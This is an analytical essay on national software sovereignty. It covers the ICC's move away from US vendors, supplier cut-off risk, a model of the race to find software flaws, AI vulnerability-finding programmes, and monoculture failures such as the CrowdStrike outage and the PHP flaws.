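The International Criminal Court (ICC) confirmed in October 2025 that it would replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, an open-source office suite from a German state-owned company. Microsoft was still convinced that month that nothing would prevent it from serving the court. In September 2026 the Russian technology site CNews reported that the ICC had decided to give up all systems from companies under US jurisdiction (*Больше никакой Америки. Международный уголовный суд полностью отказывается от ИТ-сервисов из США*, 2026). Two weeks later the Russian business daily Vedomosti reported that Microsoft had stopped working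 with the court because of US sanctions (*Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США*, 2026). Russian media have reason to emphasize the court's troubles, since it has issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin.

Leaving will take time. In 2022 the court signed a five-year contract for RelativityOne, an American cloud system in which the prosecutor's staff store and analyse evidence. Choosing a European supplier may not be enough. CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026), an article about companies that fear US sanctions, reports that ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure e-mail, also dropped the court. Even without an American parent, a Dutch firm may need American software, banks or customers, and it can lose them. Local ownership protects a customer from an order to the vendor, but the vendor may still drop the customer if it is threatened.

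The Dutch government is building a digital workplace for public bodies called DAWO, short for a Dutch phrase meaning "digitally autonomous working environment for government". TechSpot's *The Netherlands is building its own Linux OS* (2026) describes DAWO as a combination of an operating system, office programs, cloud services and management tools, and lists the treatment of the ICC among the motives. DAWO is based on NixOS, a version of Linux whose administrators describe a machine's whole setup in configuration files, so they can rebuild the same system elsewhere. The first pilots are running, and the government plans to extend DAWO to all public institutions eventually. DAWO would protect an agency from a lost licence or a blocked mail account, but it does not supply chips.

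### How soon each layer fails

The table covers only what happens if the supplier state stops the supply. A supplier state willing to order a harmful update could also disable programs on the customer's own machines.

| What the country uses | What the supplier must stop | When the customer feels it |
|---|---|---|
| AI model on the developer's servers | Access | Within hours |
| Foreign cloud or e-mail | Accounts, and with them the stored data | Within hours |
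| Subscription software on its own machines | Licence renewal | At the next licence check or renewal |
| Operating system with a permanent licence | Security updates | Over months, as known flaws pile up |
| Chips already installed | Replacements, repairs and firmware updates | Over years, or sooner if the country needs more computing power |
| Open-source AI framework | Help from foreign developers | Slowly, and only if nobody at home can maintain it |
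| Downloaded model weights | New versions | Never, for the copy it already has |

An operating system becomes less secure once its updates stop. When the vendor fixes a flaw for its other customers, attackers can compare the old and new versions, find what changed and use the flaw against every machine that did not get the fix. The supplier state can therefore make the country easier for every outside attacker to break into just by ending updates, which gradually puts the country's secrets and records at risk too.

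Open-source code is more durable because anyone who has downloaded it may keep and change it. Sanctions can still reduce a country's influence over a project, as when the Linux kernel project removed several Russian maintainers in 2024. Downloaded model weights last longest, but they need hardware to run on and fall behind newer models.

A system fails as quickly as the most exposed part it depends on. Suppose the tax office that uses AI to pick out suspicious returns keeps the model's weights, the application and all its records on its own servers, but its inspectors log in through a foreign cloud service. If that service stops, they can't open the application, even though the office's own servers still work. The ICC could face the same problem on a larger scale. An anonymous source told Justice Info that sanctions on the whole court would endanger its ability to pay staff, run its security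 and arrange catering.

### What protects a country without a full national stack?

Most remedies limit the damage of a cut-off without making one less likely. In the risk formula φ = α × β × ζ × ρ × I, they mainly reduce I, the impact. The agency with eight of its ten components in an American cloud had a risk of 0.036, assuming a cut-off would stop everything. Without any new national software, a fallback that could do 60% of the work would reduce the impact from 1 to 0.4 and the risk to about 0.014.

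For AI, the obvious fallback is an open-weight model, which an agency downloads beforehand and stores with the software needed to run it. In Anthropic's tests, one of the models that found the same flaws as Fable 5 was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer that has published the weights of earlier Kimi models. A downloaded model may therefore be good enough for much routine work. It would not replace Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. The agency also needs enough hardware to run the fallback, though it can use that hardware for less urgent work in normal times. It has to test the model on its real tasks before an emergency, because a prompt that works well on one model may not on another. Greenberg Traurig adds that switching may require fresh checks of data-handling rules and promises to customers. Using an older model from the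 same company is cheaper, but that worked in June only because the government's order covered just the two newest models.

A cloud customer can install equipment on its own premises that keeps working when the connection to the provider ends. Milward told MPs about Microsoft's version, Azure Local, but said it can run disconnected only for a period of time and for certain types of work. That could carry a ministry through a dispute of a few weeks, like the one in June. In a longer dispute, the system would still go without updates.

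Fortune reported that Microsoft has also promised to fight in court any government order to suspend its European cloud operations. The promise makes such an order politically harder to issue, but a lawsuit would not restore service until a judge suspended the order, and in June the government allowed 90 minutes to comply. Contracts also offer limited protection. Spencer Fane found that an 18-day suspension fell between the short outages for which customers usually get credits and the long ones that let them terminate. Compensation would not keep an office running, but the firm also recommends clauses that require vendors to help customers move to another model, and these are worth having.

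Escrow suits the slower layers. The vendor deposits its source code with a third party, which gives it to the customer if the vendor stops serving them. The code has to be held outside the supplier's country from the start, because under American rules giving controlled source code to a foreigner can count as an export. The customer then needs engineers who can turn the code into a working product. Britain's long struggle to rebuild Huawei's products from their source code suggests how hard that is. Escrowed code would be almost useless in the week after a cut-off, but it might let a well-prepared agency keep fixing an operating system for years.

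A second supplier helps most if it answers to a different government. In late June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). A European firm that bought from both Anthropic and OpenAI could have been left without the newest model from either. The supplier must also be willing to stay if Washington threatens sanctions, which ProcoliX apparently was not.

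### Are cut-offs too rare and costly to worry about?

Milward told MPs that a company that willingly cut off its customers would soon go out of business, and that the United States has little reason to cut off an ally because technology is among its greatest exports. Some evidence supports this. The June order was the first government action to suspend general access to an AI model, and it lasted less than three weeks. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated, and Rep. Liccardo's office's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) shows that members of Congress raised questions within a week. Early in 2026, a year after the first sanctions, American firms were still working with the ICC, and governments were warning Washington that sanctions on the whole court would hurt American companies.

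A complete cut-off of an ally's public services therefore seems unlikely. A smaller one would have far fewer drawbacks for the country imposing it. The United States had sanctioned only nine people when the International Criminal Court confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft Office. The court also backed up evidence in 2025 because it feared that Microsoft would have to stop working with it. In the first few months of the sanctions, the prosecutor's work slowed because staff were unsure what might violate them. The Dutch government had to talk to service providers to stop them from going further than the sanctions required. Washington could get much of this effect from the threat alone.

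A state that orders a cut-off may also suffer little of the disruption. In June the disruption fell on Anthropic and its customers, while the Commerce Department obtained commitments about future models. In *US sanctions*, Anderson (2026) quotes Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar at the University of Reading, who suggests that the US administration "may see the ICC as an institutional pilot". If he is right, past cases are a poor guide to how often cut-offs will happen, because officials learn from each one what they can do and how suppliers react.

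Sometimes a company withdraws services without a government order. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled a set of services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after reviewing press allegations about an Israeli military unit. Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft is a company, not a government, and decides what to offer its customers. Even if many people approve of that decision, other defence ministries would have to consider that an American company had withdrawn services from the armed forces of a close American ally.

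Because foreign shutdowns are rare, there is a good argument against rebuilding every layer at great expense, but a weaker one against inexpensive precautions such as a downloaded model and a login system that works offline. These precautions matter most where a few hours' interruption could do serious harm, as in a hospital or the control room of a power grid. They matter less in a tax office, which could probably manage with a weaker model for three weeks.

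## Do fewer defenders leave more flaws open?

If a country writes its own software, a foreign government can't order the vendor to act against it, but outside attackers can still exploit any flaw that nobody has fixed. All large programs have flaws, so a product's security depends heavily on whether defenders or attackers find them first. Thousands of researchers look for flaws in a global product such as Windows or Chrome, while a national operating system may have a few dozen. But a small product also attracts fewer attackers, and it isn't obvious whether having fewer defenders or fewer attackers matters more.

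### A race between finders

Suppose that attackers find a given flaw at an average rate of a per year, and defenders at a rate of d. In any short period, the chances that each side finds it are in the proportion a to d. The probability that the attackers get there first is therefore

P = a / (a + d)

The rates in this table are invented for illustration. A national product is assumed to have half as many attackers as a global one, but only an eighth as many defenders.

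| | Global product | National product |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' rate, a | 0.2 a year | 0.1 a year |
| Defenders' rate, d | 0.8 a year | 0.1 a year |
| Chance that attackers find the flaw first | 20% | 50% |
| Chance that they do so within the first year | 13% | 9% |
| Average time before defenders also find it | 15 months | 10 years |

Attackers find one flaw in five before defenders do in the global product, and one in two in the national product. They can also use a flaw in the national product for longer, because few defenders are left to find it. A spy who wants to read a ministry's mail year after year may value the ten years of access more than the better odds of finding a flaw first.

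The national product does better if its attackers lose interest faster than its defenders do. With d at 0.1, a would have to fall below 0.025. A smaller program may also contain fewer flaws. Attackers who find half of 20 flaws first get 10, while those who find a fifth of 100 first get 20. Having fewer flaws helps only so much, since one good flaw may be enough to get in. Low rates on both sides also help in the short run. With these numbers, the national product does better for a little over two years and worse after that, so it would keep its advantage only if the vendor replaced its code very often.

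The formula assumes that both rates stay constant, that attackers and defenders search independently, and that a flaw stops being dangerous as soon as a defender finds it. But a defender's published research can point attackers to a promising target, and a flaw stays dangerous until the vendor writes a fix and customers install it.

For a national system built from Debian, the formula gives different results for the shared code and the local additions. Defenders around the world protect the shared code, and the country benefits if its vendor passes on fixes quickly. Only the local additions, such as the management tools and the update software, depend on the small national community. Foreign code makes such a system less sovereign, but it may also make it harder to break into.

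### How long do secret flaws last?

Real rates are hard to measure because attackers don't publish what they find. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study by Ablon and Andy Bogart at RAND, an American research institute, analyzed 207 zero-days that a private group had found over 14 years (Ablon, 2017). On average, a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years after the group found it. A quarter stayed secret for less than 1.51 years and a quarter for more than 9.5 (SiliconANGLE, 2017).

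These lifetimes fit the formula's constant rate quite well, since an average of 6.9 years would put the first and third quartiles at about 2.0 and 9.6 years. They imply that d is about 0.14, far below the 0.8 in the table. RAND also found that outsiders discovered and published only 5.76% of the collection within a year, which would imply an even lower rate, about 0.06. These rates are low partly because a private stockpile consists of flaws that everyone else had missed. However, Brown, who worked for Exodus, a firm that had supplied a zero-day to a law-enforcement customer, put the average life nearer one year in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*.

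In a second 2017 study, *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris collected 2,679 serious flaws that people had reported to vendors. The flaws were in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android, and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. The researchers counted how often a second party independently reported the same flaw before the vendor published a fix. This happened to 12.7% of the flaws overall, 10.8% in Chrome, 14.0% in Firefox, 21.9% in Android and 3.5% in OpenSSL. The first version of the paper gave rates about three percentage points higher for Chrome and Firefox, partly because it counted duplicates that Google's own testing system had generated.

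The two studies differ most over short periods. RAND found that outsiders rediscovered less than 1% of the flaws in a private stockpile within 90 days. Herr and colleagues found 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android after three months. They attributed much of the gap to RAND measuring how often the public finds a stockpiled flaw, while their own study measured how often two people report the same flaw to a vendor. People who report to vendors also find many easy flaws, which a spy agency might not bother to keep.

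RAND's figures are probably the better guide to a hostile state, because Ablon and Bogart thought their collection fairly representative of a sophisticated state's arsenal. But Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the figures show how often flaws become public, not how often a rival intelligence service secretly finds them.

Both studies looked at software with users all over the world, so they offer only hints about national products. Hardly anyone rediscovered flaws in Chrome in 2009, the first full year after its release, and Herr and colleagues think this may be because few people were looking yet. OpenSSL shows that a product can have many users and few defenders. In 2014 it supported up to two-thirds of web traffic with very little funding, and its worst known flaw, Heartbleed, went unnoticed for years before two teams found it within days of each other. A government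 that paid ten people to search its own software full time might find flaws better than a widely used project with little funding.

More searchers may not always help. Herr, Ablon and colleagues (2017) noted in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* that flaws may have long lifetimes because they are hard to find, or because they are so numerous that two searchers seldom find the same one. In the second case, defenders could fix flaws for years without taking many away from attackers. Rescorla (2005) had already doubted in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* that finding and fixing flaws does much good in the long run. He drew on earlier work showing that a defender must work far harder than a dedicated attacker to prevent one break-in.

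Herr and colleagues describe a simulation suggesting that the answer depends on a product's maturity. The rate at which flaws were rediscovered was 9% in young software and less than 1% in software that people had already tested thoroughly. Flaws in a new national product are therefore likely to be easy to find, and a modest team could find many of the same ones as an attacker. The attacker will find them just as easily if the state does not pay for that team.

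A national product also loses American agencies as defenders. When these agencies find a flaw, they go through a formal process to decide whether to report it to the vendor or keep it for spying. One argument for reporting it, as CyberScoop explains, is that people everywhere use the same programs, so someone else could find the flaw and use it against Americans. That argument doesn't apply to an operating system used only in another country, so an agency that found a flaw in one would have little reason to report it.

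### Does obscurity protect a small product?

Supporters of national software can answer that attackers rarely target a product that few people use. Finding a flaw and building an attack on it takes about as much work whether the attack works on a thousand machines or a billion. The broker Zerodium has advertised payments of millions of dollars for flaws in software such as Apple's iOS, and a flaw in a document system used by one country's ministries would be unlikely to sell for that much. Criminals who want as many victims as possible therefore have good reason to attack more widely used products.

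A state that wants one country's secrets has different incentives from criminals. Suppose that the global product's attack rate of 0.2 consists of 0.15 from criminals and 0.05 from one hostile state. If the country switches to its own product, the criminals' rate might fall to 0.01 while the hostile state, which now has to get through that product, raises its own to 0.09. The total is 0.1, as in the table, but nine-tenths of it comes from the attacker the government was most worried about. The attackers who used M.E.Doc against Ukraine chose it because Ukrainian firms depended on it, even though hardly anyone outside the country had heard of it.

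Keeping the code secret does little to change this. A national operating system has to run in thousands of offices, and a foreign intelligence service needs only one copy to look for flaws. Cryptographers have long followed the rule, usually credited to Auguste Kerckhoffs, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Outsiders have found serious flaws in South Korea's compulsory security software without help from its makers.

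Even highly secret systems may be full of flaws. Euronews' *Anthropic's Mythos AI found flaws in classified US systems within hours* (2026) cites officials who said the model needed hours, not weeks. An outsider would first have to reach those systems, which is a real obstacle, but secrecy had not kept the software free of flaws. Obscurity mostly delays attackers, because they have to train specialists in an unfamiliar product. The length of the delay depends on how many people they can spare, and AI has made that less of a limit.

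### Why AI bug-finders know some code better

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

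Language models learn from enormous amounts of public text and code. For the Linux kernel, this includes the code, discussions of its past flaws, and the fixes, all of which help a model recognise similar mistakes. The security specialists Bruce Schneier, who also worked on the rediscovery study, and David Lie argue in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), on the blog Schneier on Security, that such models therefore do best on widely used open-source projects, major browsers and popular web tools. They expect Mythos to do worst, without special help, on software unlike its training data, such as industrial controls, medical devices and regional banking systems.

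National software often belongs in the second group. An attacker who points a model at it without expert guidance should find fewer flaws than in Chrome, so obscurity still gives some protection. But the vendor's own engineers will find fewer too. Schneier and Lie think that an attacker with expertise in a neglected field could make up the difference by guiding the model. A hostile state can train such experts or pay people who have worked with the product. The vendor starts with an advantage because it has the source code, the design documents and the people who wrote both, but it has to use them before the attacker catches up.

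In a Linux-based system, the effect differs between the shared code and the national additions. AI models are very good at finding flaws in the shared code, and large organisations already use them for this. As that code becomes better defended, attackers may turn to the national additions, which far fewer people examine.

AI may also have shortened the time that flaws in popular code stay secret, since many people now scan the same files with similar models. The security firm VulnCheck found that another company, AISLE, had discovered and fixed an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it. An attacker who holds a zero-day in OpenSSL should now expect to lose it sooner than RAND's figures suggest. A zero-day in a product that nobody else is scanning could still last many years.

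### Who got Mythos first?

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public, but set up Project Glasswing to let chosen defenders use the model first. The eleven launch partners included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation, all of them American. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

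In June, Project Glasswing added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners with such wide reach was a reasonable way to protect as many people as possible with a scarce tool. But it favours global software, because an attack on a product used only in a country of ten million could never affect that many people.

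Washington's June 2026 order to suspend Mythos 5 for foreigners added a second obstacle. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept access to the preview version. Constantin also reports that the order had cut off the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which suggests that ENISA already had access.

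The EU's digital spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had since received Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) adds that Anthropic had promised access three months earlier. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that ENISA got the model three months after selected partners. The headline of BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) refers to five months of negotiations, but the text dates the talks from June.

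The accounts are consistent if Anthropic promised access in early June, the American order blocked it, and ENISA first used the model in September. The five months in the headline would then run from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April, and Constantin's "cut off" would mean that ENISA lost access it had been promised but had not yet used. September is the best-supported date for ENISA's first use, though a direct statement from ENISA would settle the question.

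In the meantime, ENISA had OpenAI's models, which by September included GPT-6 Astra. It was still behind, because Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and, according to BDM, limited it to verified organisations, which did not include the agency. In October Anthropic opened a wider programme with three levels of access, which lets qualifying security teams apply for its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1. National vendors may now get Mythos 5.1 more easily, but another American order could cut off their access again.

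### More flaws than anyone can fix

Finding a flaw protects people only after someone has checked the report, written a fix and installed it. By May, Glasswing had found 6,202 possible serious flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. According to The Hacker News (2026), reviewers had confirmed 1,726 of them as real and rated 1,094 as high or critical severity. Anthropic acknowledged in June that checking, reporting and fixing had become the bottleneck.

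VulnCheck has tracked the results in Anthropic's public ledger. Nearly five months after the launch, Garrity (2026) found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that fewer than a tenth of the 26,153 findings had reached the software's maintainers. Anthropic had reported 2,096 without a confirmed fix, and only 202 were marked as fixed. In 18 cases, someone had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

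The ledger probably makes the backlog look worse than it is. Anthropic updates it rarely and in bulk, and its own dashboard listed 421 fixes when the ledger listed 202. Some findings also turn out to be unimportant. Among findings rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical, but the maintainers agreed on only 51.3%. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received five reports, one of which was a real vulnerability. VulnCheck sells a service for deciding which flaws matter, so it has some interest in emphasizing unimportant findings. Even by the dashboard's count, most reported flaws were still unfixed.

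So far the rise in recorded flaws does not seem to have led to many more attacks. Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) in August that the number of recorded flaws had risen steeply, but the number that attackers were known to have exploited had not. This is more reassuring about criminals, whose attacks tend to come to light, than about intelligence services, which try to keep theirs hidden.

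The delay can be added to the race. If L is the time in years between a defender's discovery and the installed fix, the chance that attackers find the flaw while it still works becomes

P = a / (a + d) + d / (a + d) × (1 − e^(−aL))

The second part covers flaws that defenders find first but attackers also find before the fix is in place. With the rates in the table and a half-year delay, attackers' overall chance of finding a flaw before it is fixed is 28% for the global product and 52% for the national one. If AI makes both sides ten times faster but fixing takes as long as before, the chances rise to 71% and 70%, and the global product loses its advantage. If both vendors then cut the delay to two weeks, the chances fall to 26% and 52%. Faster searching without faster fixing therefore raises the risk for both products, but slow fixes hurt global products more because they attract more attackers.

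A national vendor could patch flaws quickly, because it may have only one large customer, the state, and can know exactly which machines run its software. Global vendors have to wait for millions of owners to install an update, and some owners delay for months. But the national vendor needs engineers who understand the code well enough to change it safely, and a small community is short of them.

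### Can AI stand in for missing defenders?

AI can replace some of the people who look for flaws. In the simple formula, the national product's vendor would have to raise d from 0.1 to 0.4 to match the global product's 20%. A few engineers with a good model might manage that. Scanning the code before release, as many Glasswing partners now do, would help more, because attackers cannot find a flaw that never reaches customers. A scan that caught 60% of the flaws would leave the attackers with half of the remaining 40%, or 20% of the original number. Global vendors can run the same scan, however, which would cut their figure to 8%. AI could therefore make a national product as safe as a global product is today, but the global product would still be safer.

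The people who judge the reports and repair the code are harder to replace. Models can write fixes, and some Glasswing partners use them for this, but Anthropic says independent human review is the step that limits its reporting. A vendor with five engineers and 500 reports would have to guess which ones matter, and a model's severity ratings are a poor guide if maintainers reject nearly half of its "serious" ratings. Better models may reduce this problem. Until then, a government that wants AI to protect its national software should probably spend more on maintainers than on access to the newest bug-finding model.

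The choice of model also affects sovereignty. A vendor that sends its unpublished source code to an American company's servers gives the United States a legal route to the code of a product meant to escape American control. The vendor could instead run an open-weight model on its own machines. Schneier and Lie report that AISLE reproduced many of Anthropic's published discoveries with smaller, cheaper public models, so the vendor might still find nearly as many flaws. It might have more trouble learning which flaws are dangerous, since Mythos Preview built 181 working attacks from the flaws it found in Firefox, while Anthropic's previous best model built two.

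## Does national software break up a monoculture or create a new one?

A software flaw does more damage when many computers share it. Specialists call a large group of systems running the same software a monoculture, a term from farming, where one disease can ruin a region's harvest if everyone plants the same crop. Supporters of sovereign stacks often present them as a way out of a worldwide monoculture of American products. National products do make the software used in different countries more varied, so fewer countries fail at the same time. But a government can create a monoculture within its own country if it makes every agency replace several foreign products with a single national one.

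### The argument of 2003

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) is the best-known argument against monoculture, written when nearly all personal computers ran Windows. The seven security specialists who wrote it worried most about "cascade failure", in which an attack spreads from machine to machine by itself. The Nimda and Slammer worms had spread quickly because nearly every computer they reached had the same flaws. Spare machines protect against random faults such as a broken disk, but a spare with the same flaw falls to the same attack. Geer and colleagues therefore proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry.

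A trade association that had warned about Microsoft's dominance during the American antitrust case published the paper, and much of it is an attack on Microsoft. Geer said he lost his job at the security firm @Stake, which did business with Microsoft, because of it, though both companies denied that Microsoft was involved (eWeek's *security experts debate danger of computing monoculture*). But Geer and colleagues wrote that their comments would apply to any equally dominant company. A government that replaced Windows with its own system on 90% of its computers would exceed their 50% limit by just as much.

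Engineers replied that good maintenance could provide much of the same protection. *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003), by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, recommends careful patching and control of settings. Microsoft had issued a fix six months before the Slammer worm struck, so patched machines were safe, but Geer and colleagues took this as evidence that users cannot keep up with patches. In a 2004 conference debate with Geer, Microsoft's Scott Charney argued that forcing diversity does not solve the problem, according to notes by cdevers in *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security* (2004).

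The economic reply is that variety costs money, as Bruce Schneier, one of the seven specialists, conceded in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) on his blog, Schneier on Security. An organisation with two operating systems needs more expertise, though not twice as much, and he thought one system locked down by experts was far more secure than two run by less expert staff. He added that worms never infect everyone, partly because defenders develop and install fixes quickly.

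However, each agency's accounts leave out part of the cost of using the same software as others. Picker (2004), in *Cyber Security*, gives the example of hijacked personal computers that made the websites of Apple, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo unreachable. The owners of those computers did not pay for the damage. Similarly, an agency that buys what its neighbours use saves on training but makes it more likely that they all fail together. Agencies left to themselves will probably choose less variety than the government as a whole would want. This is a reason for a government-wide rule, but not for requiring the extra product to be domestic.

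In 2006, Microsoft announced a partial answer to the monoculture problem. Code scrambling in Windows Vista, described in CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), arranges the same programs slightly differently in each machine's memory. An attack that takes over one computer may only crash a program on the next. A national vendor can use this technique too, with little burden on its customers.

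### Ten ministries

Suppose each of ten ministries faces a 5% chance per year that its software breaks, through an attack or an accident. The table gives the results if the products fail independently.

| Products in use | All ten ministries fail | At least one fails | Average number that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 0.5 |
| 2, with five ministries each | 0.25% | 9.75% | 0.5 |
| 5, with two ministries each | 1 in 3.2 million | 23% | 0.5 |
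| 10 | 1 in 10 trillion | 40% | 0.5 |

The 40% is the chance that at least one of the ten ministries fails, 1 − 0.95¹⁰. The last column stays the same because diversity spreads the failures out without reducing them. Spreading them out helps a lot against sabotage and outages, since nine working ministries can help the tenth, but no ministry can help if all ten are down.

A spy may gain from the same change. If all ten ministries receive the same cabinet papers, a spy needs to get into only one of them, and the chance of that rises from 5% to 40%. If each ministry keeps its own secrets, varied systems do much less harm, because the spy reads half a ministry's files per year on average in every row. A government could therefore use varied systems for its public services and a single, closely guarded system for papers that all ministries receive.

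The table applies to countries as well as ministries. If ten countries each replace a global product with their own, the world moves from the first row to the last. But if each country requires all ten of its ministries to use the national product, every government is still in the first row, with a new vendor. A government moves down the table only if some of its ministries keep a different product. The Ukrainian accounting program M.E.Doc was a national monoculture, and South Korea created another by requiring people to install particular security programs.

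Even allowing for Schneier's objection, using two independent products can make it less likely that all ten ministries fail. Suppose that splitting the staff between two products raises the yearly risk of each from 5% to 8%. The average number of failed ministries rises from 0.5 to 0.8, but the chance that all ten fail drops from 5% to 0.64%. That chance stays below 5% until the risk of each product exceeds about 22%.

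A determined state can also attack each product separately. Securosis' *Ranum's Right, for the Wrong Reasons* cites Stuxnet, malicious software that used unpublished Windows flaws and also reached obscure industrial control programs. To attack ten products at once, a state needs ten attacks ready, which is harder but still possible for a large intelligence service.

### Do separately written programs fail separately?

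In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Engineers had proposed running several such versions of a critical program and accepting the majority's answer, which works well only if the versions rarely fail together. Twenty-seven students at two American universities, working from the same specification and without discussing it with each other, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. In 1984 the researchers ran all of them on a million more and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested 28th version.

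Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. Some students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not always on a computer with limited precision. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The shared failures involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher cannot explain them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

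Diversity still helped a great deal. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that an average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, while two programs chosen at random both failed on about 13. If the failures had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to others. The inputs were also random, whereas an attacker who wants to break both programs will look for the inputs on which both fail.

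Very low estimates of joint failure are therefore hard to believe. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence at extremely low failure rates. The table's figure of one in ten trillion depends entirely on that assumption. If two of the five percentage points of risk instead come from a component that all ten products contain, all ten ministries fail together about once in 50 years, roughly 200 billion times the rate in the table.

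### Two failures of shared software

In July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike, not an attack, crashed millions of Windows computers around the world. Plato, a consultant, writes in *Software Monocultures* that the outage crippled Delta Airlines' flights for days and that Delta sued CrowdStrike. Plato thinks standardising on one product is good for security on balance, and calls such outages irritating but not unusual.

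Windows computers without CrowdStrike's software kept working during the July 2024 outage. An airline could have protected half of its machines by running a second security product on them, which would have been much cheaper than replacing Windows. A country's own security product would limit a similar accident to that country, but it could do just as much harm there if every ministry had to install it and received updates at the same moment.

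Two flaws in PHP that became public in October 2026 were in a layer that few ministers would think to make sovereign. PHP is a programming language used, by some estimates, by more than 70% of websites. Both flaws could let an outsider run code on a web server without a password. They were in the code that manages memory and handles errors, which nearly every request to a PHP website uses. A ministry that wrote its own website in PHP and ran it on a domestic server with a national operating system could still have had both flaws.

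Governments responded by taking services offline. PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October. The next day, 32 British government services were offline, mainly as a precaution while staff installed updates, a minister told the House of Lords (Xinhua's *32 British gov't services offline amid PHP security threat* (2026)). France's interior ministry put all its websites into maintenance, and Finland's state IT provider also took services offline. Many systems will take longer to fix. Greig's *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026) cites a count of at least 758,000 internet addresses running versions of PHP that no longer receive fixes, and an estimate by Cisco Talos that about half of the vulnerable systems may never get one.

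Attackers achieved less than many people had feared. Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws four days before the fixes appeared, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). But as of 22 October, officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had seen no successful break-in despite millions of attempts (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Six days later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and that China-linked hackers had breached a network tied to the US government. Precautionary shutdowns probably interrupted more public services than the attackers did, but those shutdowns were also a loss of availability caused by the shared code.

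The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces the first signs of one of the flaws to a 2024 audit that Germany's publicly funded Sovereign Tech Agency paid for. No one then knew how to exploit the flaw, and the small security team could not agree on a fix because each option would have broken something. Work stopped and restarted for months until AI-assisted researchers demonstrated the danger in August 2026. A country with its own web language would have escaped that October's emergency, but it would have had to find its own flaws and pay its own maintainers. Paying a few more PHP maintainers would have cost far less and protected every country that uses PHP.

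### New code or a new label?

By 2014, Geer no longer saw Windows as the main monoculture in critical infrastructure. In an essay that Slashdot excerpted, he pointed instead to widely reused parts such as OpenSSL, the encryption library. Many "national" products consist largely of such parts. A government can test a proposed alternative by listing the serious flaws of the past few years and counting how many would have affected both the old product and the new one.

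Replacing Windows with a national version of Linux protects a government's desktops from flaws in Windows, but it may make the government as a whole less secure. If its servers already run Linux, the change leaves it with one kind of system instead of two, so a single flaw in the Linux kernel can threaten both the desktops and the servers that hold tax records.

Replacing one Linux distribution with a national copy of another adds very little diversity. The copy inherits most of the original's flaws and may get the fixes later. PHP's developers, for example, sent their fix in advance to several distributors, so that customers could update as soon as the flaws became public. A national vendor that was not among those distributors would have started work only when attackers could already study the fix.

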